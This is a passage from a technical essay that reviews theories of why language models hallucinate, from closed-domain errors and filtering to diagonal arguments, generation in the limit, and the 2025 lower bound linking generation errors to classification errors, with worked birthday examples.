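A prompt can also contain a source text and ask for a summary, a translation or an answer based on it. If the model adds facts that are not in the source, the error is a closed-domain hallucination. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument for why such errors must occur, because a system can filter them out by checking the output against the source. A birthday missing from the training data cannot be checked this way. They also note that OpenAI reported a greater reduction in closed-domain errors than in open-domain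 ones, where the model has no source text.

The argument is sound as a claim about information, but it needs a reliable check, and early checks often failed. *HALT-RAG* (2025) reports that researchers in 2020 found hallucinations in over 70% of the one-sentence summaries they examined, and that early checkers suffered because they were trained on single sentences but used to check whole documents. Later models detect unsupported claims much better but can also reject correct summaries. On Persian texts in *PerHalluEval* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite caught 99.1% of the hallucinated summaries but accepted only 65.5% of the correct ones.

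Suppose a system uses this checker on 1,000 summaries, of which 300 contain hallucinations. It releases about 460 summaries, only 3 of which contain hallucinations, so the error rate falls from 30% to about 0.6%. Filtering can thus nearly eliminate these errors, as Kalai and Vempala argue. But it also withholds about 240 correct summaries. The system could generate new summaries to replace them, but this would take more computation.

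Without a filter, errors remain common. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) reports hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers based on supplied documents, including 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites its sources. The sample is too small for precise rates. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, ran a much larger test for Kamiwaza AI with 35 openly available models. He generated the documents from a database, so he knew every correct answer, and asked some questions that the documents did not answer. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions, and other leading models invented answers to 5–7%. With 200,000 tokens, he tested 11 models, and all of them invented answers to more than 10%.

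All of these errors were avoidable, because the prompt contained enough information to show that the answer was missing. The increase with length suggests that the models have trouble searching long texts, a computational limit rather than a statistical one. *HalluWorld* (2026) supports this distinction with tests in simulated environments such as grid maps and chess. The best models made few errors about what they observed directly, but still made errors about what they had seen earlier and what would follow from an action. Models can therefore hallucinate even when the prompt contains the facts they need to avoid it, and the missing mass of the training data does not predict how often they will.

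### Steps of the proof that need something new

Both steps of the 2023 proof need changes to cover prompted answers. The first step uses calibration to show that a model produces unseen statements about as often as real text does. The second uses sparsity and regularity to show that nearly all of these unseen statements are false.

The first part of the 2023 argument relies on the Good-Turing estimate, but the training documents are not a sample of what users will ask. A theorem about prompts therefore has to introduce the prompt distribution μ separately and assume some connection between μ and the training data.

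Calibration over whole statements also does not imply calibration of the answers to a prompt. Suppose real text mentions Ann and Ben equally often, and each has only two possible birthdays.

| Statement | True probability | Model's probability | Model's probability given the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, 1 May (true) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Ann, 2 May (false) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ben, 1 June (true) | 50% | 50% | 66.7% |
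| Ben, 2 June (false) | 0% | 25% | 33.3% |

The model gives 25% to both Ann's true birthday and Ben's false one, and the average of their true probabilities is also 25%. The other two statements have exactly their true probabilities, so the model is perfectly calibrated over whole statements. But when a prompt names Ben, the model gives 66.7% to his true birthday and 33.3% to the false one, while the probabilities in real text are 100% and 0%.

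Requiring calibration for each prompt separately is impractical because most prompts are too rare for anyone to learn or test the right probabilities. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) similarly says that scores estimating whether a response contains a hallucination cannot be guaranteed to be calibrated for each specific input. Requiring calibration on average over prompts is more realistic, but it again requires a choice of μ. For a prompt that never occurs in real text, such as the one about the elves, the true probability of a response is zero divided by zero, so calibration is undefined.

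The second part of the proof needs many falsehoods for each prompt, not just many in total. Suppose there are 1,000 questions about lunches, each with a million possible answers, and 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each question has one true answer, so there are 2,000 facts and a billion falsehoods. Facts are very sparse overall, but if a user asks only yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses will be right half the time.

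Regularity must also hold among the answers to each question, but a prompt can contain evidence about its answer. For example, someone called Noel may be more likely than other people to be born in December, so a model that has never seen his birthday can still do better than a random guess.

Using the version of the 2023 theorem for several types of facts, with each person's birthday as a separate type, does not remove the need for these changes. A person has only one true birthday, so the monofact rate for each type is at most 1/n. With 1,000 types and 99% confidence, the deduction for sampling error is about 8.9/√n, which is always larger, so the bound is negative for any amount of training data. Even a positive bound would apply to the probability of generating both the name and a false date, rather than the probability of a false date once the prompt has supplied the name.

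### Requirements for a theorem about prompts

A lower bound on the error rate of prompted answers would need the following:

- **A prompt distribution.** The theorem must specify μ and how it relates to the training data.
- **A count based on questions.** Some quantity in the training data must indicate how often a prompt drawn from μ asks for a fact that the data do not settle. The monofact rate ignores which questions users ask.
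- **Calibration of responses.** The condition must concern p̂(r | c), the probability of a response given the prompt, and average over prompts in a way that a trained model can plausibly satisfy.
- **Enough false alternatives for each prompt.** The bound must reflect how many plausible wrong answers a question has, since a guess between two answers is much safer than a guess among 365.
- **Uncertainty given the prompt.** Neither the training data nor the wording of the question may make one of the unseen answers much more likely than the others. This excludes prompts that contain their own answers.
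- **A rule for correct responses.** Every prompt, including one with a false premise, needs a defined set of responses that do not count as errors, and the rule must cover "I don't know".

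## Theories from 2024 on that define error over inputs

Several theories published since 2024 include the prompt from the start. They treat a model as a rule that turns an input into an output, and count an output as an error if it is not acceptable for that input. None of them uses the monofact rate or calibration, and some make no assumption about how often users ask each question.

### Errors that every computable model makes

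Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, define a model as a computable function, meaning a program that halts on every input string and returns an output string. A function f, the ground truth, gives the only correct output f(s) for each input s. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f(s) for at least one input s. This definition is broader than "plausible falsehood" because it also counts gibberish. Read literally, it counts "I don't know" as an error wherever f(s) is something else, although Xu and colleagues remark in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

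Their proof uses diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that there are more real numbers than natural numbers. A program can list all inputs and all models of a certain kind, such as those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The models' outputs form a table with a row for each model and a column for each input, and the proof defines the ground truth by changing every entry on the diagonal. Three models and three yes-or-no questions are enough to illustrate this step.

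| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | no | **no** |
| Ground truth f | no | no | yes |

Model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 on question 1 and model 2 on question 2. In the full table, every model is wrong on at least one question, so none computes f.

Further training doesn't help, because the list has a separate row for each stage of a model's training. The construction also isn't circular, even though the training examples come from f itself. In Xu and colleagues' numbering, the model in row k has been trained on at most the answers to questions 0 to k − 1, so the answer to question k can still be chosen to contradict row k.

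A small change to the argument makes every model in the list err infinitely often. If f(sₖ) differs from the outputs of all rows from 0 to k on sₖ, then the model in row k errs on question k and every later question. This version needs open-ended answers, because a yes-or-no question has no third answer to use when the models give both. When the list contains a single model, the argument shows that for every computable model there is a computable ground truth on which it errs infinitely often.

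The result is limited because the proof fixes the list of models first and then builds a ground truth, f, to contradict them. Since f is computable, some program outside the list gets every answer right. Xu and colleagues infer that hallucination is inevitable in practice because their formal world is part of the real one, but that inference requires the answers to real questions to behave like f.

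Xu and colleagues do give more natural examples. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n over a two-letter alphabet, so a model with polynomial running time cannot list them all when n is large. Deciding whether statements about the addition and order of natural numbers are true takes even longer in the worst case. Models fail at these tasks because they require too much computation, but that does not explain why a model gets a stranger's birthday wrong. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not account for errors on problems within a model's computational ability, and that the theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f from outside its training examples, such as by searching a database.

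The theorem thus shows that errors exist but does not give their rate. It assumes infinitely many possible prompts but defines no probability distribution over them, so it treats a question that users ask every day the same as one that nobody will ever ask.

### How probable those errors are

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, strengthen the diagonal argument. They replace the single correct output for each input with a non-empty set of acceptable outputs, and they construct one such ground truth for which every computable model errs on infinitely many inputs. They then consider how probable those inputs are, defining hallucination probability as the error rate over prompts drawn from μ.

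Suppose the prompts are numbered from 0 and users ask prompt i with probability 1/2ⁱ⁺¹. Suppose also that a model errs on prompt 20 and every later prompt, as the diagonal argument requires of the model in row 20. The model errs on infinitely many inputs, but the total probability of those inputs is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. If users instead asked only prompt 20, the same model would always be wrong. A model that errs on infinitely many inputs can therefore have any error rate above zero, up to 100%.

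Suzuki and colleagues prove a positive theorem for training data made up of m prompts drawn independently from a prompt distribution μ, each with an acceptable answer. They show that one training method can push the hallucination probability below any chosen level, with any chosen confidence, once m is large enough. This holds for every μ and every ground truth that has an acceptable answer to each prompt.

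The method, a "rote memorizer", stores the training pairs, repeats the stored answer for a known prompt, and returns an empty string for any other. It can err only on prompts missing from its training data, so its error rate is at most the prompts' missing mass, which tends to zero in expectation as m grows. The Good-Turing estimator works here too, because the training prompts and the users' prompts come from the same distribution. It would use the number of prompts that occur exactly once, instead of the number of such facts as in the 2023 theorem.

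How much data the method needs depends on μ. To fix the amount in advance, Suzuki and colleagues assume a known limit on how often long prompts occur. With an alphabet of A symbols and a share q of prompts longer than n characters, their sufficient number of examples is about

m = (Aⁿ⁺¹/q) · ln(Aⁿ⁺¹/(2q))

where q must be less than half the target error rate and less than half the permitted probability of failure. Take 27 symbols (the letters and a space) and suppose that only 0.4% of prompts are longer than 20 characters. An error rate below 1% at 99% confidence then takes about 2 × 10³⁴ examples.

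Suzuki and colleagues concede that the number can be huge, and they show that without further assumptions no method can do much better in the worst case. They conclude only that if hallucinations cause trouble in practice, one should look for the cause in the data or the algorithm, not in the diagonal argument. This follows from their theorem, but the theorem gives no reason to expect a low error rate from any feasible amount of data. It assumes nothing that would let a model infer the answer to one prompt from the answers to others, and arbitrary facts can't be inferred that way either.

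They set the 2023 theorem aside as a result about training data whose distribution differs from that of the real world. This is a misreading, since Kalai and Vempala draw their training documents from the real distribution. The two results agree because, if the distribution stays fixed while the training data grow, the missing mass tends to zero and the 2023 lower bound becomes trivial.

### Generating new strings in the limit

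A separate line of work replaces probabilities with a game. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) start with a list of candidate languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, each an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly chooses one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time. It may repeat strings, but every string of K must appear eventually. After each step, the algorithm outputs a string of its own and gets no feedback. The algorithm generates from K in the limit if, from some step on, it outputs only strings of K that the adversary has not yet shown. An output outside K corresponds to a hallucination.

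Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that one algorithm achieves this for every countable list, meaning every list whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because identification, the task of working out which language is K, is impossible for many such lists, as Mark Gold proved in 1967. Dana Angluin later characterised the lists for which identification is possible.

For example, suppose one candidate language contains all integers and, for each s, another contains all integers from −s upwards. If the adversary has shown every number from −3 to 20, K could be the set of all integers or the set that starts at −3, −4 or any lower number. The adversary can prevent an algorithm from ever settling on K. But 21 belongs to every remaining candidate, so an algorithm that always outputs a number above the largest one shown never makes a mistake.

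*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes the general algorithm, which also looks for safe strings. At step n, the algorithm builds a chain of candidate languages that contain every string shown so far, each contained in the one before it. It outputs a new string from the last language in the chain whose number in the original list is at most n. After enough steps, K is in the chain and any language further along is a subset of K, so every output is valid.

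The theorem guarantees that errors eventually stop, but for infinite lists it gives no bound on when they stop. It also gives no error rate, since the game has no distribution over strings. For finite lists, Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that the algorithm is right as soon as it has seen a certain number of distinct strings. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) points out that this number depends only on the list, not on the adversary's choice of language or the order of the strings.

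### Completing a given prefix

In the prompted version, the adversary also supplies a prefix at each step. The algorithm's output must begin with that prefix, belong to K and be new. The original game is the special case in which every prefix is empty.

Some prompts have no valid completion, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan restrict the adversary to either robust or non-trivial prompts. A prompt is robust if every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of it. A prompt is non-trivial if K contains at least one completion that the adversary has not yet shown. With robust prompts, generation in the limit is possible for every countable list of candidate languages, even if the algorithm has never seen an example that begins with the prompt.

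Non-trivial prompts are harder because the algorithm must find out which candidates can complete the prefix. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that the algorithm can succeed if it can also test whether a candidate language lies inside a given regular language, which is a set of strings that a machine with finite memory can recognise. An ordinary program can perform this test for context-free languages, a family that includes the set of correctly nested brackets. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open what is possible for other lists of candidates without the test.

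Kleinberg and Mullainathan show what prompts change with a toy example of two languages over the letters a and b. Both languages contain every string that begins with a. L₁ also contains the odd-length strings that begin with b, and L₂ also contains the even-length ones. Adding a letter c that begins no string in either language gives three kinds of prompt, which begin with a, b or c.

| Prompt | Valid outputs if K is L₁ | Valid outputs if K is L₂ |
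|---|---|---|
| a | new strings beginning with a | new strings beginning with a |
| b | new strings of odd length beginning with b | new strings of even length beginning with b |
| c | none | none |

Without prompts, an algorithm can output new strings beginning with a forever and never err. If prompts are allowed, the adversary can show a million strings beginning with a and then ask for a completion of b. The algorithm must choose between an odd and an even length with no evidence for either. A single example beginning with b would settle the choice, but no number of examples fixed in advance is certain to include one. The guarantee for finite lists therefore fails when prompts are added, because the algorithm can no longer avoid subjects on which it lacks information.

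The prompt c resembles the question about the 15 elves of San Salami. Any output that begins with c is an error, so both restrictions exclude such prompts, and the theory does not define a correct way to refuse. One could admit c by adding refusals to both languages. Each refusal would begin with c, and there would have to be enough different wordings that a new one is always available.

The restriction to countable lists also excludes an unlimited supply of arbitrary facts. Suppose K contains all true inequalities between numbers and one birthday for each of infinitely many people, and that any combination of birthdays is possible. Without prompts, an algorithm can output new inequalities forever, but with prompts, the adversary can ask for each person's birthday just before revealing it. For any deterministic algorithm, some combination of birthdays makes every one of its guesses wrong.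 This does not contradict the theorem, because the possible combinations are uncountable, by Cantor's argument. A countable list needs some rule that connects the birthdays, which arbitrary facts lack.

Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, define a prompt differently, as a request for a new object with a given label. A hypothesis h assigns a label to every object, for example a caption to each image. At each step the adversary reveals an object, its true label and a prompt. Every prompt must have infinitely many valid outputs under every hypothesis, so a question with one right answer qualifies only if different wordings of the answer count as different outputs.

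Li and colleagues measure success separately for each prompt. In the strongest version, there is a number d such that, once the generator has seen d distinct examples for a prompt, it answers that prompt correctly from then on. Such a d exists for a class exactly when a quantity called its Prompted Closure dimension is finite. In the toy example, with the labels a, b and "not in the language", d = 1 is enough because a single example of b shows whether the valid length is odd or even.

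In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's version, no fixed bound holds for the toy example because the count includes examples unrelated to the prompt. Li and colleagues avoid this by counting only examples of the prompt, but their guarantee does not cover prompts with fewer than d examples. Their count is based on questions, as a lower bound for prompted answers would require, but the guarantee establishes when errors must stop and does not estimate how often they occur.

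Li and colleagues also prove that some classes allow generation after a fixed number of examples even though no algorithm can learn, in the usual statistical sense, to tell their valid strings from invalid ones. The generator can again keep to safe strings. Any theorem that derives generation errors from classification errors, as the 2025 theorem does, therefore needs a further condition that prevents the generator from doing this.

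### Validity against breadth

The algorithm that outputs ever larger integers is always right but leaves out most of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their general algorithm may likewise generate from smaller and smaller parts of K, and they asked whether this loss is necessary.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, show that for most interesting lists it is. They return to probabilities and let the training data be n independent draws from a distribution that gives positive probability to every string in K and to no other string. They then define two properties:

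- **Consistency.** As n grows, the probability tends to 1 that every string the trained model can produce is valid and new.
- **Breadth.** As n grows, the probability tends to 1 that the model can produce every valid string missing from its training data.

If a list does not allow identification in the limit, no algorithm in a broad class achieves both. The class includes every model that generates text token by token. In the game, an algorithm with both properties would eventually be able to produce all the unseen strings of K and nothing else. For a token-by-token model, a program can check whether the model is able to produce a given unseen string, and so whether that string belongs to K. The program could then pick the first language in the list that agrees with all its checks so far. Each wrong language before K would eventually fail some check, so the program would settle on K. It would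 thus identify K in the limit, which is impossible for these lists.

In the integer example, breadth would require the model to decide whether −4 is valid after seeing only the numbers from −3 to 20. Kalavasis and colleagues show that allowing the model to omit finitely many valid strings does not remove this difficulty, provided that the set of strings it can produce eventually stops changing.

Consistency without breadth is possible for every countable list, and for lists that do not allow identification, the probability of failure can fall exponentially with n. This probability is taken over random training sets, and a model fails if it can produce even one invalid or repeated string. A model that produces one falsehood in a trillion outputs counts as a failure, just like a model that is usually wrong, so the probability does not measure how often a model makes false statements. The impossibility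 result therefore shows only that errors exist, like Das and Srivastava's existence claim.

Kalavasis and colleagues do not model prompts. They prove that consistency and breadth are compatible for every countable list if the training data also contain strings marked as invalid, and they suggest that feedback in post-training could play this role. Questions with exactly one right answer provide such negative examples automatically. If the training data give Mia Holdner's birthday as 4/1, the other 364 dates are false. With a countable list of candidate answer keys, an algorithm can always use the first key that fits the data. Each wrong key before the true one gives a wrong answer to some question, and the algorithm will reject that key when the data eventually include the question. The trade-off between consistency and breadth is therefore a problem for open-ended questions, where a correct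 answer does not rule out the others, and does not explain errors about birthdays.

### Learning to give one correct answer

Many questions have a large number of correct answers, and a user needs only one. A mathematical problem may have millions of valid solutions that differ in method or wording. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) study how to learn to answer such questions from examples of correct answers. The training data are m questions drawn independently from a distribution μ, each with an answer from a demonstrator. In the simplest case, every question has at least one correct answer and the demonstrator always gives one. The learner's error rate is the probability that it answers a new question from μ incorrectly.

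The standard method is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest cross-entropy loss. It works well if the demonstrator's habits belong to a small known class Π, because the error rate is then at most 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m with probability at least 1 − δ. But a model of those habits has to predict which of many correct solutions a person will write, and in which words. Joshi and colleagues instead assume only that the rule separating correct answers from incorrect ones belongs to a known finite class R. The demonstrator may choose among correct answers in any way.

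Maximum likelihood can fail under this weaker assumption. Suppose there is one question with 200 possible answers and two candidate rules. The true rule accepts 101 answers and the false rule accepts 100. Only one answer satisfies both rules, and the demonstrator always gives it. If each candidate model spreads its probability evenly over the answers its rule accepts, the false model assigns every demonstration a probability of 1/100 and the true model only 1/101. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false model, which answers correctly 1% of the time however many demonstrations there are.

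The example is contrived, since repeating the demonstrator would always be correct. A richer class that allows any distribution over acceptable answers would solve this case, but Joshi and colleagues show it can fail on questions missing from the training data. If only 0 is correct under one rule and both 0 and 1 are correct under another, demonstrations of 0 never rule out the second rule. Maximum likelihood then permits the answer 1 on every new question, even if 1 is always wrong.

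Their own method keeps a weight for each candidate rule and starts with all weights at 1. For each training question it does the following:

1. It answers with whatever the rules of greatest total weight accept.
2. It looks at the demonstrated answer and sets the weight of every rule that rejects it to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every rule that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own.

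The learner never finds out whether its own answer was correct. The total weight still cannot grow, because the learner chose the answer with the most support. Before the update, the rules whose weights double therefore have no more total weight than the rules that accept the learner's answer and drop to zero. The true rule always survives, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With a million candidate rules, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes on any sequence of questions. A plain majority vote among the surviving rules can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

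To answer new questions, the learner picks a random stage of this training process and gives the answer it would have given then. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate is at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ))/m

With a million rules and 100,000 demonstrations, the bound is about 0.4% at 99% confidence, even with logarithms to base 2. It applies to the error rate on prompts drawn from μ, but it is an upper bound for one learning method, whereas the 2023 theorem gives a lower bound for all methods that produce calibrated models.

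The method achieves this accuracy without matching the demonstrator's distribution. Joshi and colleagues show that matching can be impossible even when answering correctly is trivial. In their extreme case, every answer to every question is correct, so a learner needs no data. But there are infinitely many questions, so no amount of data is enough to learn how a particular demonstrator would answer all of them. A lower bound that depends on calibration therefore does not automatically apply to a learner trained only to be correct.

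For large models the bound is weak. Joshi and colleagues suggest treating log|R| as the number of parameters, with at most 32 bits each. With a billion parameters, the guaranteed error rate falls below 100% only after more than 500 billion demonstrations. The bound also depends on how much the candidate rules connect different questions. For the birthdays of 1,000 people there are 365¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer keys, so log₂|R| is about 8,500 and the bound is uninformative before about 136,000 demonstrations. If users ask about everyone equally often, a learner that only memorises answers would know 99% of the birthdays after about 4,600. Neither this learner nor the one the bound covers can infer the birthday of someone the demonstrations never mention.

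## The 2025 theorem with prompts

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on generation errors from classification errors. A model can avoid errors by keeping to safe outputs, so the bound includes a miscalibration term, which grows when the model produces safe outputs more often than they occur in the training data. The theorem covers prompts and holds for every model and prompt distribution.

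### Valid and erroneous responses

An example in this setting is a pair (c, r) of a prompt c and a plausible response r. The prompt comes from the prompt distribution μ. For each prompt, the plausible responses fall into two sets:

- V_c, the valid responses;
- E_c, the erroneous responses.

If the prompt asks for Mia Holdner's birthday in a fixed format, V_c contains the right date and "I don't know", and E_c contains the other 364 dates. If the prompt asks for a biography, any response that contains a falsehood belongs to E_c. Because the sets depend on the prompt, the theory also covers responses that contradict the prompt, such as a wrong count of the letters in a word in the prompt. If a question has a false premise, V_c can contain the responses that reject it.

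The training distribution p(r | c) and the model p̂(r | c) both give the probability of response r to prompt c. The model's error rate is the sum of μ(c) · p̂(r | c) over all pairs (c, r) in which r is an error. For a set S of pairs, p̂(S) is the probability that a prompt drawn from μ and the model's response to it form a pair in S, and p(S) is the same probability for responses drawn from the training distribution. The training distribution never produces errors.

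The theorem assumes that training examples are ideal dialogues whose prompts follow the same distribution as users' questions. Distillation, in which developers train one model on another's conversations, is similar. Kalai and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic for training data in general. They expect even higher error rates when it fails but do not prove this.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

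The classification task in the theorem is the Is-It-Valid problem. Each example starts with a fair coin toss and a prompt drawn from μ. On heads, the response is drawn from the training distribution and is always valid. On tails, it is drawn uniformly at random from the erroneous responses to the prompt. A classifier receives the prompt and response and must label the pair valid (+) or an error (−). A classifier that ignores the pair is wrong half the time.

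The task is easy for some kinds of text and impossible for others. Anyone who knows English spelling can spot the errors in "Greatings. How kan eye help?" Spotting the error in "There is 1 G in CAT" requires counting letters, which some models do badly. But the statement that Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29 contains no sign that it is false. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) use this contrast to explain why pretrained models get grammar right and one-off details wrong.

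Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task. Let K be the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt. The classifier labels a response valid if p̂(r | c) is greater than 1/K, and an error otherwise. For birthdays K is 364, so the classifier labels a date valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, or about 0.27%. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates gives each one 1/365, just below the threshold. The misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the probability that this classifier mislabels an example. The classifier requires no training, and the model doesn't have to be shown any errors, because the false examples exist only in the analysis.

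### The bound

Theorem 1 of the preprint (Theorem 2 in the peer-reviewed version) states that for any error-free training distribution and any model,

error rate ≥ 2 · err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ

The fraction is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt, divided by the smallest number of erroneous ones. For birthdays it is 2/364, or 0.0055. The symbol δ, which stood for a probability of failure in earlier bounds, here measures miscalibration. With T for the set of all pairs to which the model gives a probability above the threshold,

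δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|

In other words, δ compares how often the model gives a response from its own high-probability set with how often the training distribution does.

The inequality relates two error rates of the same model, so it involves no training algorithm, number of documents or confidence level. The fraction plays the role that sparse facts played in the 2023 theorem, but it is based on the alternatives for each prompt instead of all falsehoods together. The misclassification rate replaces both the missing mass and regularity, because it is high whenever the model cannot tell true responses from false ones. To get a numerical bound from training data, one still has to show that err_iiv is large. For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues do this by counting the prompts that are answered exactly once in the data.

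Suppose 80% of users' birthday questions are about people whose birthdays the model has learned, and 20% are about people the training data never mention. The training distribution always gives the right date. The model also gives the right date for the first group, but it picks one of 365 dates at random for the second.

- **Misclassification.** The classifier accepts the right dates of the known people and rejects their wrong ones. For the others it rejects every date, including the right one. Valid examples about these people make up half of 20% of the Is-It-Valid problem, so err_iiv is 0.10.
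- **Miscalibration.** T contains only the right dates of the known people. Both the model and the training distribution produce these 80% of the time, so δ is 0.
- **Bound.** The error rate is at least 0.20 − 0.0055 − 0, or 0.1945.
- **Actual error rate.** A random date is wrong 364 times in 365, so the model errs on 0.20 × 364/365, or 0.1995, of all questions.

The bound is much less informative if the model responds to the second group in other ways. The table assumes that one in 365 of these people was born on 1 January.

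| Response about unknown people | err_iiv | δ | Bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random date | 0.10 | 0 | 0.1945 | 0.1995 |
| Always 1 January | 0.10 | 0.1995 | −0.0049 | 0.1995 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.0055 | 0 |

The model that always answers 1 January is wrong as often as the one that picks a random date, but the theorem guarantees nothing about its error rate. Any bound of this form has this limitation, because the models in the last two rows have nearly the same misclassification rate and the same miscalibration, yet one of them never errs.

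If μ puts all its probability on the empty prompt, every pair consists of that prompt and a whole text. V_c and E_c become the sets of all valid texts, V, and all erroneous texts, E, and the theorem becomes

error rate ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

with a threshold of 1/|E|. Take 1,000 people, of whom the data mention 800, and let the model first choose a name at random and then a date as in the first row of the table. There are 364,000 false birthday statements. If "I don't know Zdan's birthday" and similar sentences also count, there are 2,000 valid ones. The ratio is again 0.0055, the misclassification rate is again 0.10, and the bound is again 0.1945. The numbers agree because this model generates names exactly as often as the users in the prompted example ask about them.

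### The proof

The proof splits all pairs into those above the threshold (T) and those at or below it (B). The classifier makes two kinds of mistake, accepting errors in T and rejecting valid responses in B. Here k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt.

1. **Above the threshold.** Let r be an erroneous response to c with a probability above 1/K. The model produces this pair with a probability of more than μ(c)/K. In the Is-It-Valid problem, the pair occurs with probability μ(c)/(2|E_c|), which is at most μ(c)/(2K). Each accepted error therefore adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate.
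2. **Below the threshold.** Half of the examples in the Is-It-Valid problem come from the training distribution, and all of those are valid. The probability of a wrongly rejected valid response is therefore p(B)/2. The model's own probability of responding from B is at least p(B) − δ, because T and B together contain all pairs, so p̂ and p differ by the same amount on both. At most k/K of this probability can fall on valid responses, since a prompt has at most k of them and each has a probability of at most 1/K. The remainder, at least p(B) − δ − k/K, falls on errors.
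3. **Sum.** Adding the two parts gives an error rate of at least twice the misclassification rate, minus k/K, minus δ.

In the birthday example with random dates, all the errors are in B, and p(B) and p̂(B) are both 0.20. The proof allows for up to 0.0055 of probability on valid responses in B. The model puts only 0.20/365, or about 0.0005, on them, which explains the gap between the bound and the true error rate.

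Step 1 can lose much more. Suppose a model always gives the right birthday a probability of 50% and five wrong dates 10% each. It errs half the time, but the classifier wrongly accepts five of the 364 wrong dates, so err_iiv is 0.007. T contains every response that the model or the training distribution produces, so δ is 0, and the bound is about 0.008. A low misclassification rate therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate.

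The factor of 2 can hardly be improved, because err_iiv is near one half when nothing distinguishes valid responses from errors, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Kalai and colleagues also note that the proof still holds if one adds nonsensical responses as a third category, counts them as model errors, and leaves them out of the Is-It-Valid problem.

### Why pretraining tends to make δ small

Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, and a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by a simple adjustment. Multiply the probability of every response in T by a factor s, and then rescale so that the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1 again. Horokh and Rizzo write out the calculation for the unprompted case. In the notation used here, it gives

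loss(s) = loss(1) + log(1 + (s − 1) · p̂(T)) − p(T) · log s

The first logarithm comes from the rescaling, which lowers all probabilities when s is above 1. The last term is the gain on the training texts in T. The slope of this function at s = 1 is p̂(T) − p(T), and its absolute value is δ. So if δ is not zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss.

For example, suppose 90% of a model's outputs are in T, compared with 80% of texts in the training distribution. Setting s to 4/9 lowers the model's share to 80% and its average loss by 0.064 bits per text. With prompts, the rescaling is done separately for each prompt but with the same s, and the slope is again p̂(T) − p(T). The preprint's formula for the prompted loss omits the factor p(r | c), which weights responses by how often they occur. The calculation requires this factor, and Kalai and colleagues include it in the peer-reviewed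 version.

This argument about what training should achieve is not part of the theorem. It assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment and that training finds it. It also uses the average loss over the whole training distribution, whereas developers can only minimise the loss on a finite sample. A model that just repeats its training documents fits the sample closely, but its δ equals the missing mass because it gives no probability to potential facts it has not seen. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) notes that calibration forces a model to give such facts some probability.

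A small δ is a much weaker requirement than calibration in the usual sense, because δ compares only two totals, at a single threshold. In a talk about the paper, Vempala pointed out that any coarsening of the training distribution meets this requirement, so it is no stricter than the perfect calibration of the 2023 theorem. A model that gives all plausible responses equal probability also has a δ of 0, because none of its probabilities exceeds the threshold. With prompts, the totals also average over questions, so overconfidence about sports can cancel underconfidence about history.

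Because the theorem requires only this weak form of calibration, it applies to more models. The weaker requirement also makes δ easy to estimate, unlike the miscalibration in the 2023 theorem. An auditor can sample training responses and the model's own responses, then compare the fractions to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold, without checking whether any response is true.

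Three models from Horokh and Rizzo's notes show how the terms of the unprompted bound interact.

| Model | Error rate | err_iiv | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the training distribution exactly | 0 | Nearly 0 | 0 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0 | Nearly 1/2 | Nearly 1 |
| Generates all valid texts with equal probability | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second row assumes that "I don't know" is rare in the training data, and the third assumes that there are more errors than valid texts. In the first row, the classifier may reject some very rare valid texts, and the ratio |V|/|E| covers these mistakes. The third model doesn't match the training distribution, yet it is calibrated in the sense of δ and never errs. So calibration alone does not cause hallucination, but a calibrated model that cannot recognise valid responses has to err.

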